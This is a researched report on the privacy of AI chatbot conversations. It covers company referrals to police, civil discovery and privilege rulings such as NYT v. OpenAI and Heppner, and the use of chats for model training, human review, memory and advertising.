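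Police can also ask for an emergency disclosure, and OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) applies the same test of danger to those requests. OpenAI's published counts of emergency requests cover these requests from police, not the company's own referrals to police.

Other exceptions allow disclosure with the user's consent, to protect the company's own rights or property, or when the company inadvertently found evidence of a crime. A company that scans chats for threats would struggle to argue that it found such evidence inadvertently. If a court decided that the SCA does not cover AI assistants, American companies would be freer to report, because the ban on voluntary disclosure would no longer apply.

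The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not a private company acting on its own initiative, so police generally need no warrant to read what the company sends them. They would still need one to demand the rest of the user's history.

A different rule applies to child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a company that learns of apparent material to report it to a national clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports to police. This duty applies even if no child is in immediate danger. The law does not require companies to look for the material, but OpenAI and Anthropic both search for it.

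OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received in the same period. Anthropic sent 15,079, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. Most of Anthropic's reports therefore began with an uploaded file rather than something a user wrote.

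Neither company publishes how many users it has reported to police for threats of violence. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to give Waldvogel and De Vynck the number.

### Tumbler Ridge and the reports that followed

In June 2025 OpenAI detected an account whose owner had been talking to ChatGPT about gun violence. Employees reviewed the conversations and banned the account. They found no credible and imminent plan, so the company did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

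Software had flagged the conversations and people had read them, so whether OpenAI called the police depended on the threshold it had set. A report would have given Canadian police about eight months to act. Nobody knows whether they would have had grounds to do so, but a court order to release the conversations may help outsiders judge OpenAI's decision.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister that February, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its referral process. It had begun refining the criteria months earlier with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, contains the looser test. Employees notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and they may do so even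 if the user has not explicitly discussed a target, means and timing.

Darren Zhou's case is the best evidence that referrals can work. According to a police affidavit, from March 2026 Zhou repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and described waiting by her car to shoot her after volleyball practice. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which alerted police in Palm Beach County, Florida, in May. Police identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts, including "Cant wait to smell you". He pleaded guilty in August to charges based on the texts and the chats, and a judge sentenced him to eight years' probation.

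Zhou's messages described an identifiable victim, a method and a place, and his conduct outside the chat made them more credible. The Florida woman's alleged messages named a target and a weapon, but the published accounts mention no date and no preparation beyond the gun. As of early October, Anthropic had not commented on her case.

Reports can also cross borders. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a man in Brazil who told ChatGPT that he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him. Christakis cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg and the Tumbler Ridge attack as examples of what is at stake when companies judge alarming conversations. The call-out shows that a mistaken judgment could send armed police to someone's home.

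In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a service that stores users' content to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Anthropic accepts that some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act, but it is unsettled whether Article 18 covers ordinary private chats. If it does, a company must report some statements by the woman in Lyon that it would not have to report if the woman in Ohio made them.

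### What companies tell their users

The table compares the wording in force in October 2026 on reports a company makes without a request. xAI's policy refers to the company as SpaceXAI.

| Company | When it may disclose a conversation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others"; the privacy policy also allows sharing to protect rights and property | Trained employees |
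| Anthropic | To prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", address illegal activity or enforce its terms | Not stated |
| Google | To protect the "rights, property or safety" of Google, its users or the public | Not stated |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, suspicious activity, breaches of its terms and other situations | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury; crimes against Microsoft, its employees or its customers | Not stated |
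| xAI | To protect rights and property, or the personal safety of "any person" | Not stated |

Anthropic's wording dates from 8 July 2026 and remained in the version that took effect on 10 September, shortly before the Florida arrest. According to ConductAtlas's comparison, the previous policy allowed disclosure when necessary "to protect the health and safety of you or any other person". The same words appear in Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), so the company could already report dangerous users before July. The July text names law enforcement as a recipient and adds serious harm to property as a ground for disclosure. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as added clarity about sharing data with third parties, and states that the July changes apply only to consumer accounts.

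Some of this wording is broader than the SCA's emergency exception, which does not cover damage to property. If the SCA applies to assistants, a company would need another exception to report a user who threatened only to burn down an empty building. It might argue that the user consented by accepting its terms. In its consumer terms, Anthropic also reserves a right to report users to law enforcement at its "sole discretion".

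Cheon and colleagues tested such policies against eight criteria. They adapted these mainly from the rules that let doctors, therapists and communications providers break confidentiality to prevent harm:

- The conversation involves serious harm to life or physical safety.
- The harm is imminent.
- The person, place or group at risk is identifiable.
- A human decides on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts count.
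- The report goes to a suitable recipient, which for self-harm would not be the police.
- The company hands over only the information needed.
- The state separately controls the use of the conversation to punish the user.
- The company publishes its procedure in advance and tells the user about the report once the danger has passed.

The paper allows narrow exceptions to the requirements that a threat be imminent and have an identifiable target. If someone writes about buying a gun for an attack but names no date or place, the company could still report the threat after a human reviewer had confirmed that the person intended the attack and had a realistic chance of carrying it out.

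Three evaluators read 27 public documents from the six companies in the table, leaving out the criterion about punishment because only the state can meet it. OpenAI came closest to meeting the others. It was the only company to say that people assess flagged conversations before a referral, and the only one to exclude self-harm from police reports, in a notice from August 2025. No company disclosed the specific facts that trigger a report, required an identifiable target, or said that it tells users afterwards, although five of the six normally notify users when a government requests their data. A user may therefore never learn that a company gave her chats to the police on its own initiative.

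OpenAI's good result depends on giving its narrow safety notice priority over its broad privacy policy, and the company does not say which prevails. The evaluators at first gave priority to the broad provisions, then changed the rule and rejudged seven of the 48 items. If the privacy policy prevails, no company limits referrals to threats to life or physical safety. The evaluators were also the study's authors, so their agreement on 41 items shows that they applied their guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines are right. They examined only US companies' public documents at one point in time and did not review Grok's use within X. A company's internal rules could be stricter or looser than its published ones.

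The finding about thresholds and notice is firmer than the ranking of companies, because it holds whichever document prevails.

### Preventable deaths and false alarms

Supporters of referral can point to Tumbler Ridge, where a company knew something alarming that the police may not have known, and to Zhou's ex-girlfriend, who is alive. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, so the company may be the only one able to warn anyone. American law already accepts this reasoning for therapists. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Cheon and colleagues cite a proposal to give AI companies a similar, narrow duty.

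But unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, an assistant company sorts through the messages of hundreds of millions of strangers. Suppose the woman in Ohio gets a third letter from her insurer and types that she could kill whoever runs the insurance company. She is venting, and a friend would know it. Cheon and colleagues would not report her, since she has no plan, means or date.

Even accurate software would flag many people like her, because real attackers are so rare. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in a million of them were planning an attack, that would be 800 people. Software that caught all 800 but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless users would also flag about 800,000 harmless people. If human reviewers then cleared 99.9% of those, the police would still receive about 800 mistaken reports, one for every real attacker. These rates are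 invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

No company has published error rates for its police referrals. The nearest available figures are for account bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. That rate is a poor guide to mistakes about threats of violence, since Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. A banned user knows about the ban and can appeal it, whereas someone reported to the police by mistake may never learn of the report, or may learn of it only when officers arrive.

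A company's failure to report a threat is much more visible than a false alarm. Families of victims of the shootings in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University have sued OpenAI. The alleged Florida State gunman had discussed a mass shooting with ChatGPT. Florida officials have also sued the company and opened a criminal investigation. OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida State attack. Because missed threats bring this kind of pressure and there is almost no public record of false alarms, companies will probably report more people than they would if both kinds of error were equally visible.

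Fear of a report might also stop people from asking for help, though the evidence for this is indirect. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance. They also cite a more relevant study, in which fear of coercive treatment led patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Nobody has yet shown that referral policies make chatbot users more guarded, but the danger seems greatest for people at risk of suicide, whom a police visit may harm.

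When a user may be at risk of self-harm, companies can alert someone other than the police. OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026, which lets a ChatGPT user choose someone the company may alert after a trained person has reviewed the conversation. The alert contains no chat details or transcript. In July, Meta began alerting parents when teenagers' chats with its AI suggest self-harm, and it says it will err on the side of caution when a teenager's intent is unclear. Both companies describe which conversations can trigger these alerts and say that people review them, so they could probably publish similar information about their reports to the police.

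## Conversations as evidence in lawsuits

In a civil lawsuit, a private opponent can demand someone's conversations with an AI assistant. In the United States this happens through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant records that the other requests. Federal rules exclude privileged material, such as a client's letters to her lawyer, and limit demands to what is proportional to the needs of the case, but chats have no general exemption.

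An opponent in a lawsuit can either demand chats from the user, who must then search his own phone, computer and accounts, or subpoena the company for them.

### Demands on the user

If the woman in Ohio sued her insurer for ending her coverage, the insurer's lawyers could ask for every chat in which she discussed the policy. She uploaded the warning letter with her first question, so the date of that chat would show when she had read it.

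A boy known in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, arguing that their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health. His case is one of the 12 that Waldvogel and De Vynck found. Defence lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public record. In one from October 2024, when he was 14, he asked what his father meant by saying a million-dollar settlement ought to make him happy. By late July 2026 he had settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta. His lawyer said the chats had no bearing on how the case ended. People who sue over psychological harm make their state of mind relevant, so they are probably more likely than most litigants to face demands for their chats.

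In a Michigan lawsuit, a tyre salesman's former employer accused him of soliciting its customers after he moved to a rival. The salesman's lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices as a show of transparency. The employer found a conversation from after the lawsuit began in which he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted a year earlier. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information, and awarded the employer legal fees for the extra work he had caused. The lawsuit continues.

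### Subpoenas to the company

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) makes it much harder to get chats from the company, because its ban on disclosing content has no exception for civil subpoenas. American courts have long applied this rule to email, so lawyers who want a person's messages usually have to get them from that person. A judge can order the person to download their chats and hand them over. The SCA lets providers give account records to private parties, so a subpoena might still reveal who owns an account.

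Under a policy published in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands only from two California courts, or from other states' courts if a California court has endorsed the demand. The demand should identify the account, for example by email address, and specify the records and dates it covers. As with government requests, OpenAI normally notifies the user first. If a lawyer wants the opposing party's data, OpenAI may refuse to produce anything until the lawyer has tried to get it from that party. Anyone who wants the chats of the woman in Lyon must instead serve the demand on OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, using methods valid under Irish law.

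The policy limits disclosure to what the law permits, but it does not name the SCA. Whether the SCA covers AI assistants is also an open question, which a judge addressed in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in December 2026.

### Strangers' chats in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

When someone sues an AI company, the company has to hand over its records, which can include the chats of people with no connection to the dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other publishers followed. They also allege that ChatGPT can reproduce their articles word for word. In May 2024 they asked for logs of conversations related to their content.

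OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it could not search billions of them without first decompressing every one, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

Also in May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would normally delete, including those of chats that users had deleted themselves. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

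On 9 October 2025, Wang ended OpenAI's duty to preserve all ChatGPT logs, with effect from 26 September, TechRound reported. But the logs already saved stayed accessible, and OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged, according to Willison (2025) in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. A chat that someone deleted in July 2025 could therefore last well beyond the usual 30 days.

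On 14 October the publishers asked for the entire sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the matches. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 10 November, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied.

The sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). It excludes chats from business and API customers. OpenAI removed names, passwords and other identifying details, and only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants were to see the chats.

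OpenAI mainly objected that the order ignored proportionality. The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant, or roughly 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The rest could include letters to partners and questions about immigration status or personal finances. OpenAI also cited a law review article on how often anonymisation fails. Even without a name, a chat can identify someone through details such as an illness, a job and a small town.

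The publishers argued that they needed the complete sample because they couldn't show how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, or whether people use it in place of a newspaper, without knowing what the other conversations contain. OpenAI offered summary data on how people had used ChatGPT, but the publishers would then have had to trust OpenAI's searches and classifications. Wang pointed to a similar case in which music publishers obtained a sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered those records voluntarily.

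Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He relied on the reduced size of the sample, the de-identification and an existing order restricting use of the material. He also gave little weight to users' privacy in chats they had voluntarily shared with OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court later rejected a similar argument about voluntary use, but it was applying the Fourth Amendment, which does not limit private litigants.

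In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce "the reservoirs of 78 million and 10 million logs", again after de-identification, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases and quotes the order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these 88 million logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Including the first sample, the court has ordered OpenAI to produce 108 million conversations, though the publishers may not have received them all. OpenAI's public timeline of the case, which runs to October 2026, records its compliance with the first order but does not mention the second.

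In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding for two years that it could search them for the publishers' content. Their lawyers based this on the testimony of an OpenAI employee, much of which is secret. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment but had previously denied wrongdoing in the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026). If the accusation is true, OpenAI could perhaps have found the relevant chats without a sample of strangers' conversations. But the publishers refused a targeted search when OpenAI offered one. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on OpenAI's central defence, that copyright law's fair use doctrine permits the training (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

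### Heppner, Warner and chats about the case itself

People involved in a legal dispute often ask an assistant about it, and two protections might keep their opponents from obtaining those conversations. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, such as notes on strategy. In civil cases, an opponent can sometimes overcome work-product protection by showing a substantial need for the material.

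Sharing a legal question with an outsider usually defeats attorney-client privilege, while sharing work product usually defeats its protection only if the material reaches the opponent or is likely to.

On 10 February 2026 two federal judges reached opposite results. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home.

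Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected attorney-client privilege for three reasons. Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. And Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff thought this last point was a closer call, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they had not told him to use it, so Rakoff held that the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users who ask for it that it can't give formal legal advice. If the lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. Rakoff also held that sending the reports to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

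Rakoff rejected work-product protection because the lawyers had neither requested the documents nor set out their strategy in them. In May a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud and wire fraud.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan refused to let defendants see how a woman suing them without a lawyer had used AI tools. According to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*, the defendants had asked too late, and Patti also held that they were trying to probe her thinking about her case. He reasoned that using an AI program did not reveal her work to an adversary because such programs are "tools, not persons".

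These rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Patti considered only work product and so did not contradict Rakoff on attorney-client privilege. The judges differ on whether work-product protection covers what a person prepares for herself. Rakoff thought it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, while Patti protected a litigant who was acting as her own lawyer.

Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that Rakoff was wrong on this point. The federal civil rules protect material prepared "by or for" a party, and the criminal rules protect documents made by the defendant. Rakoff reasoned that the criminal rule did not apply because it limits what a defendant must hand over in discovery, and agents had seized Heppner's documents with a warrant. Roth and Wexler accept that prosecutors might still have won by showing a substantial need. Their argument seems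 stronger for civil cases, where the rule's wording is clear, although one federal appeals court has refused to protect material that clients prepare.

### Later rulings

Later decisions have mostly protected litigants. In *Morgan v. V2X* in March 2026, a federal court in Colorado held that work-product protection covered AI material made by a man without a lawyer. According to Mondaq's *AI on Trial*, the court also barred both sides from putting confidential case material into an AI service unless its provider had agreed by contract not to train on it or pass it on.

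On 3 June a Texas business court held that a litigant's ChatGPT conversations were protected as work product and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The next day in New York, Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, blocked subpoenas that sought from the AI company all the prompts, uploads and replies a self-represented defendant had used to prepare his filings. *AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg and Clinton, 2026) concludes that courts more readily protect people without lawyers, and that the position of people with lawyers remains uncertain.

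If the woman in Ohio sued her insurer without a lawyer, her chats about drafting the complaint would probably be protected. Her original question about whether she was still covered probably would not be, because she typed it before she expected a lawsuit.

A Dutch court was stricter in a criminal case where investigators found that a suspect had asked ChatGPT to draft a message to his lawyer. On 12 June 2026 a judge in Rotterdam held that entering the information into ChatGPT disclosed it to an outsider, because OpenAI stores it and may use it for training. The prosecution received the conversations. The law firm CMS notes that Dutch law can protect a document intended for a lawyer even before the client sends it, so the suspect might have kept the protection if he had drafted the message on paper. CMS expects the same reasoning to apply in civil cases. Another Dutch judge could disagree,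 since this was a first-instance ruling.

### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, soon after the order to preserve deleted chats. He argues that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because society benefits when people speak frankly to them, and that people now take the same questions to AI. Courts could create such a privilege without new legislation, as the Supreme Court did in 1996 for conversations between psychotherapists and their patients. It reasoned that the interests the privilege served outweighed the loss of evidence.

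No US statute or appeals court had recognised an AI privilege by June 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *'AI privilege'* (2026). Laura Abelson, a law professor who specialises in evidence, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that a court was very unlikely to recognise one without legislation. Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*, objects that every recognised privilege rests on a trusting relationship with a human being, such as a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined.

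A second difficulty is deciding which conversations a privilege would cover. People use the same chat window for recipes, spreadsheets and suicidal thoughts, and Robbins doubts that courts could sort millions of conversations by purpose after the fact. A privilege covering every conversation would hide valuable evidence. Roth and Wexler cite a suspect in recent Florida killings who asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime. The usual exception for communications that further a crime might cover that question, but not a confession typed a week later.

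The privilege would also benefit Altman's company, OpenAI. Chat logs can be the main evidence of what a chatbot told someone who then came to harm, so a broad privilege could protect OpenAI in lawsuits over its own product unless the user, or the family after the user's death, could waive it. A privilege limits what courts can use as evidence, so it would not by itself stop a company from training on chats or give users as much secrecy as they have with a doctor.

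Roth and Wexler prefer to extend existing law. Courts already protect a client's conversations with some non-lawyers, such as interpreters and accountants, if those people are "necessary, or at least highly useful" for getting legal advice. The same test could cover someone who used a chatbot to organise her facts before meeting an overworked public defender. Some courts require the helper to be nearly indispensable, so many chats would fail the test, and Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner's might have failed it. Their proposal would also do little to protect the Ohio woman's question about insulin, which was unrelated to legal advice. A separate privilege for health questions would be easier to define than Altman's general one, though courts would still have to decide which chats it covered.

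### The Tumbler Ridge logs

Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI in California over the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the conversations secret. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered their release on 8 December, The Canadian Press reported.

American courts presume that the public may see court records, so anyone who wants secrecy must give specific and compelling reasons. Corley found that OpenAI had not done so. She considered a blanket request especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy. The British Columbia government opposed secrecy, and in more than a month no one in the province had claimed a privacy interest.

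Corley allowed narrow redactions, including for conversations with tactical advice on making explosives and other weapons. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case.

OpenAI also argued that the SCA prohibited disclosure, but Corley held that it had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to unseal records in one set of lawsuits, so other judges can still find that the SCA covers AI assistants if a company makes a better case. Even so, the ruling weakens the main legal barrier to civil litigants getting chats directly from an AI company. If other courts agree with Corley, the insurer's lawyers could subpoena OpenAI for the Ohio woman's chats, and she would have to rely on the relevance and proportionality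 limits on discovery and on OpenAI's willingness to object.

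## How assistant companies use conversations commercially

Most users' chats will never reach a police officer or a judge, but the companies that store them use them to train models, build profiles of users and, in some cases, choose advertisements. They also let staff read chats and share data with suppliers and marketing partners.

Two academic studies compare what the companies' terms allow. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and assessed them mainly against California's privacy law, the broadest in any US state. Christakis compared the policies, help pages and on-screen settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. Neither study audited a company's systems, so they are evidence only of what companies reserve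 the right to do.

### Model training

King and colleagues concluded that all six developers train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Anthropic was the last to adopt this default. Until September 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if users opted in or sent feedback. It then asked existing users to accept new terms, with the setting that allows training already turned on.

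The entries below come from Christakis, except Meta's, which come from King and colleagues and Meta's own announcements.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | How to opt out | Chats or users left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Temporary chats |
| Anthropic | On | Switch off "Help Improve Claude" | Incognito chats |
| Google | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Switch off "Keep Activity" | Temporary chats; teenagers who have not opted in |
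| Meta | On | No clear route in its policies; Europeans can object | Incognito Chat |
| xAI | On | Separate settings on X and on Grok's own site | Private chats |
| DeepSeek | Allowed by its policy; default unclear | A right to opt out, with no clear description of the setting | None stated |

ChatGPT users who opt out of training keep their chat history, but Gemini users who switch off "Keep Activity" can't easily return to chats they start afterward. Someone who wants to follow up on last week's answer about her treatment therefore has a reason to leave training on.

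The opt-outs also have exceptions. Anthropic can still use chats flagged by its safety classifiers to train its safety models. OpenAI and xAI can train on a whole conversation if the user rates a single reply. Since January 2026, X's terms have given it a licence to use prompts and replies "for any purpose", which is hard to reconcile with its training opt-out.

Companies argue that real conversations make better models. OpenAI tells users in its settings that training "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues call this guilt-shaming, because it presents the company's interest as a public good. They also object that businesses get privacy by default, while consumers have to find it in a menu, and they want companies to ask before training on anyone's chats. Companies would probably get far less data if they had to ask, since most people don't change their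 settings.

Some users worry that a model might repeat their words to a stranger. Christakis cites an experiment in which researchers got Google's Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book by asking it to continue passages. An outsider looking for the Ohio woman's chat would have no opening passage to give the model, and the chat would probably appear in the training data only once. Her risk is therefore small, but it is somewhat higher for a researcher who tests a distinctive unpublished theory on a chatbot.

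Companies are also widening what they train on. Google announced in July 2026 that it would train on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

### Human review

All five companies that Christakis studied reserve the right to have people read conversations to check quality, investigate misuse or help with support requests. Opting out of training removes one reason to read a user's chats, but safety reviews continue and can include temporary chats. None of the companies routinely tells users when it selects their chats for review.

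Safeguards vary by company. Google and Anthropic separate a chat from the user's account before review. OpenAI requires its staff and contractors to sign confidentiality agreements. xAI and DeepSeek say that only authorised personnel have access, but give little further detail.

These safeguards have fallen short at Meta. In 2025 *Business Insider* interviewed contract workers who reviewed chats for the company. According to King and colleagues, the workers said they routinely saw information that could identify users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

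### Memory and profiles

A memory feature makes an assistant more useful. If the assistant remembers the Ohio woman's diabetes and her medicines, it can warn her about a drug that might interact with them. The feature also gives the company a condensed profile of her, which is easier to use commercially than months of scattered chats.

ChatGPT's memory is on by default, and users can switch it off or delete entries. By May 2025, Google, Meta and Microsoft also personalised answers across chats, and Claude has gained a memory since then. xAI added memory to Grok in April 2025, let users turn it off, and initially excluded those in the EU and Britain.

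Google can use more than chats to build profiles. If a user connects Gmail or Google Photos to Gemini, Google may use that data to create "personal insights" about the user and their relationships, and it warns that the data may concern health or religion. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT record the apps and websites a person uses.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios that the more a system knows about someone, the more naturally it can ask for further private details. She expects companies to find it hard to resist making money from that knowledge.

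### How a chat becomes an advertising signal

Suppose the woman in Ohio uses ChatGPT's free plan and asks for a week of cheap dinners. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the main parts of the process, though not their exact order:

1. OpenAI's software checks whether it may show her an ad. It shows none if she appears to be under 18, if the chat is temporary or if the topic is sensitive.
2. It identifies the context and intent of the conversation, in this case saving money on food.
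3. It compares these with each ad's title, text and landing page, and with the targeting choices and "context hints" that advertisers supply.
4. If personalisation is on, it also uses signals from her past chats, her memories and the ads she has clicked or hidden.
5. It ranks the suitable ads by relevance and by the advertisers' bids, among other factors, and places a labelled ad below the answer.
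6. It records whether she clicks or hides the ad, which can affect the ads she sees later.

The grocery company behind the ad receives totals from OpenAI, such as how many people saw or clicked the ad. OpenAI does not give the company her name, chats, memories or IP address.

She can still reveal information to an advertiser herself. If she clicks an ad, the advertiser's website can record her visit, as any website can. If the advertiser aimed that ad at people asking about missed payments, it could guess her problem from the click alone. OpenAI says it will prevent very narrow targeting. If she messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees those messages.

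For most users, advertising mainly affects what data OpenAI itself holds. It produces a list of topics that interest each user, which the user can view and delete, and gives the company a financial reason to keep conversations longer.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, initially for logged-in adults on the Free plan or Go, its cheapest subscription. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and all business and education accounts have no ads. Logged-out users began seeing ads in April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

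Ad personalisation was on by default in OpenAI's US test. A user who switches it off still sees ads based on her current chat. To avoid ads altogether, she can pay for Plus or accept fewer messages and no image generation on the Free plan. OpenAI said it would not initially offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area, where the GDPR and other EU rules restrict them.

OpenAI does not allow ads near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, but its FAQ does not say whether a sensitive chat can influence an ad shown somewhere else. If the assistant's memory of the woman includes "has diabetes", the rule alone would not stop OpenAI from showing her an ad for sugar-free meals beside a recipe the next day. In February, Christakis also found no clear promise to keep sensitive data out of advertising profiles.

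OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access. According to Christakis, the company lost almost $8 billion in 2025, and around one in 20 of its weekly users has a paid plan. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it has not published those measures.

Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in May 2024 and described ads as a last resort. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the month the test began, compared the company's course to Facebook's early decisions about advertising. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials against ads in chatbots and argued that even clearly separated ads would compromise an assistant meant for thinking and working. Altman replied that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people".

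Altman has a point about access, since someone who can't afford insulin probably can't afford a monthly subscription either. But what followed fits Hitzig's concern about gradual change. Within six weeks the ad test was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI's internal target for 2026 was $2.4 billion. On 30 April OpenAI disclosed for the first time, in a new US privacy policy, that it may receive information from advertisers about users' purchases to measure whether ads work. Its *EU privacy policy* also provides for receiving information from advertisers.

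### Meta's ads and the companies without them

Unlike OpenAI, Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads that people see elsewhere. Since 16 December 2025, a chat with Meta AI about hiking can lead to ads for boots on Facebook or Instagram. Meta also uses some conversations held through its smart glasses this way. WhatsApp chats with Meta AI do not affect the ads on a person's other Meta accounts unless she has linked her WhatsApp account to them.

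At launch Meta excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea. It offered no way to opt out of this use specifically, although people can adjust their general ad preferences. Meta argues that people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant. That is reasonable for someone who follows a hiking page, but less reasonable for someone who asks an assistant a private question and may not think of it as activity on Facebook.

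Meta says it does not use conversations about health, politics, religion and some other sensitive topics to personalise ads. As written, this rule protects the woman with diabetes better than OpenAI's does, because it limits how Meta uses the chat, not only where an ad appears. But software has to decide what counts as health. A question about stretching a monthly budget after the price of medicine rises could be classified as either money or health. Meta's Incognito Chat avoids this problem because, as Christakis and Swire point out, a company can't derive advertising signals from text it can't read.

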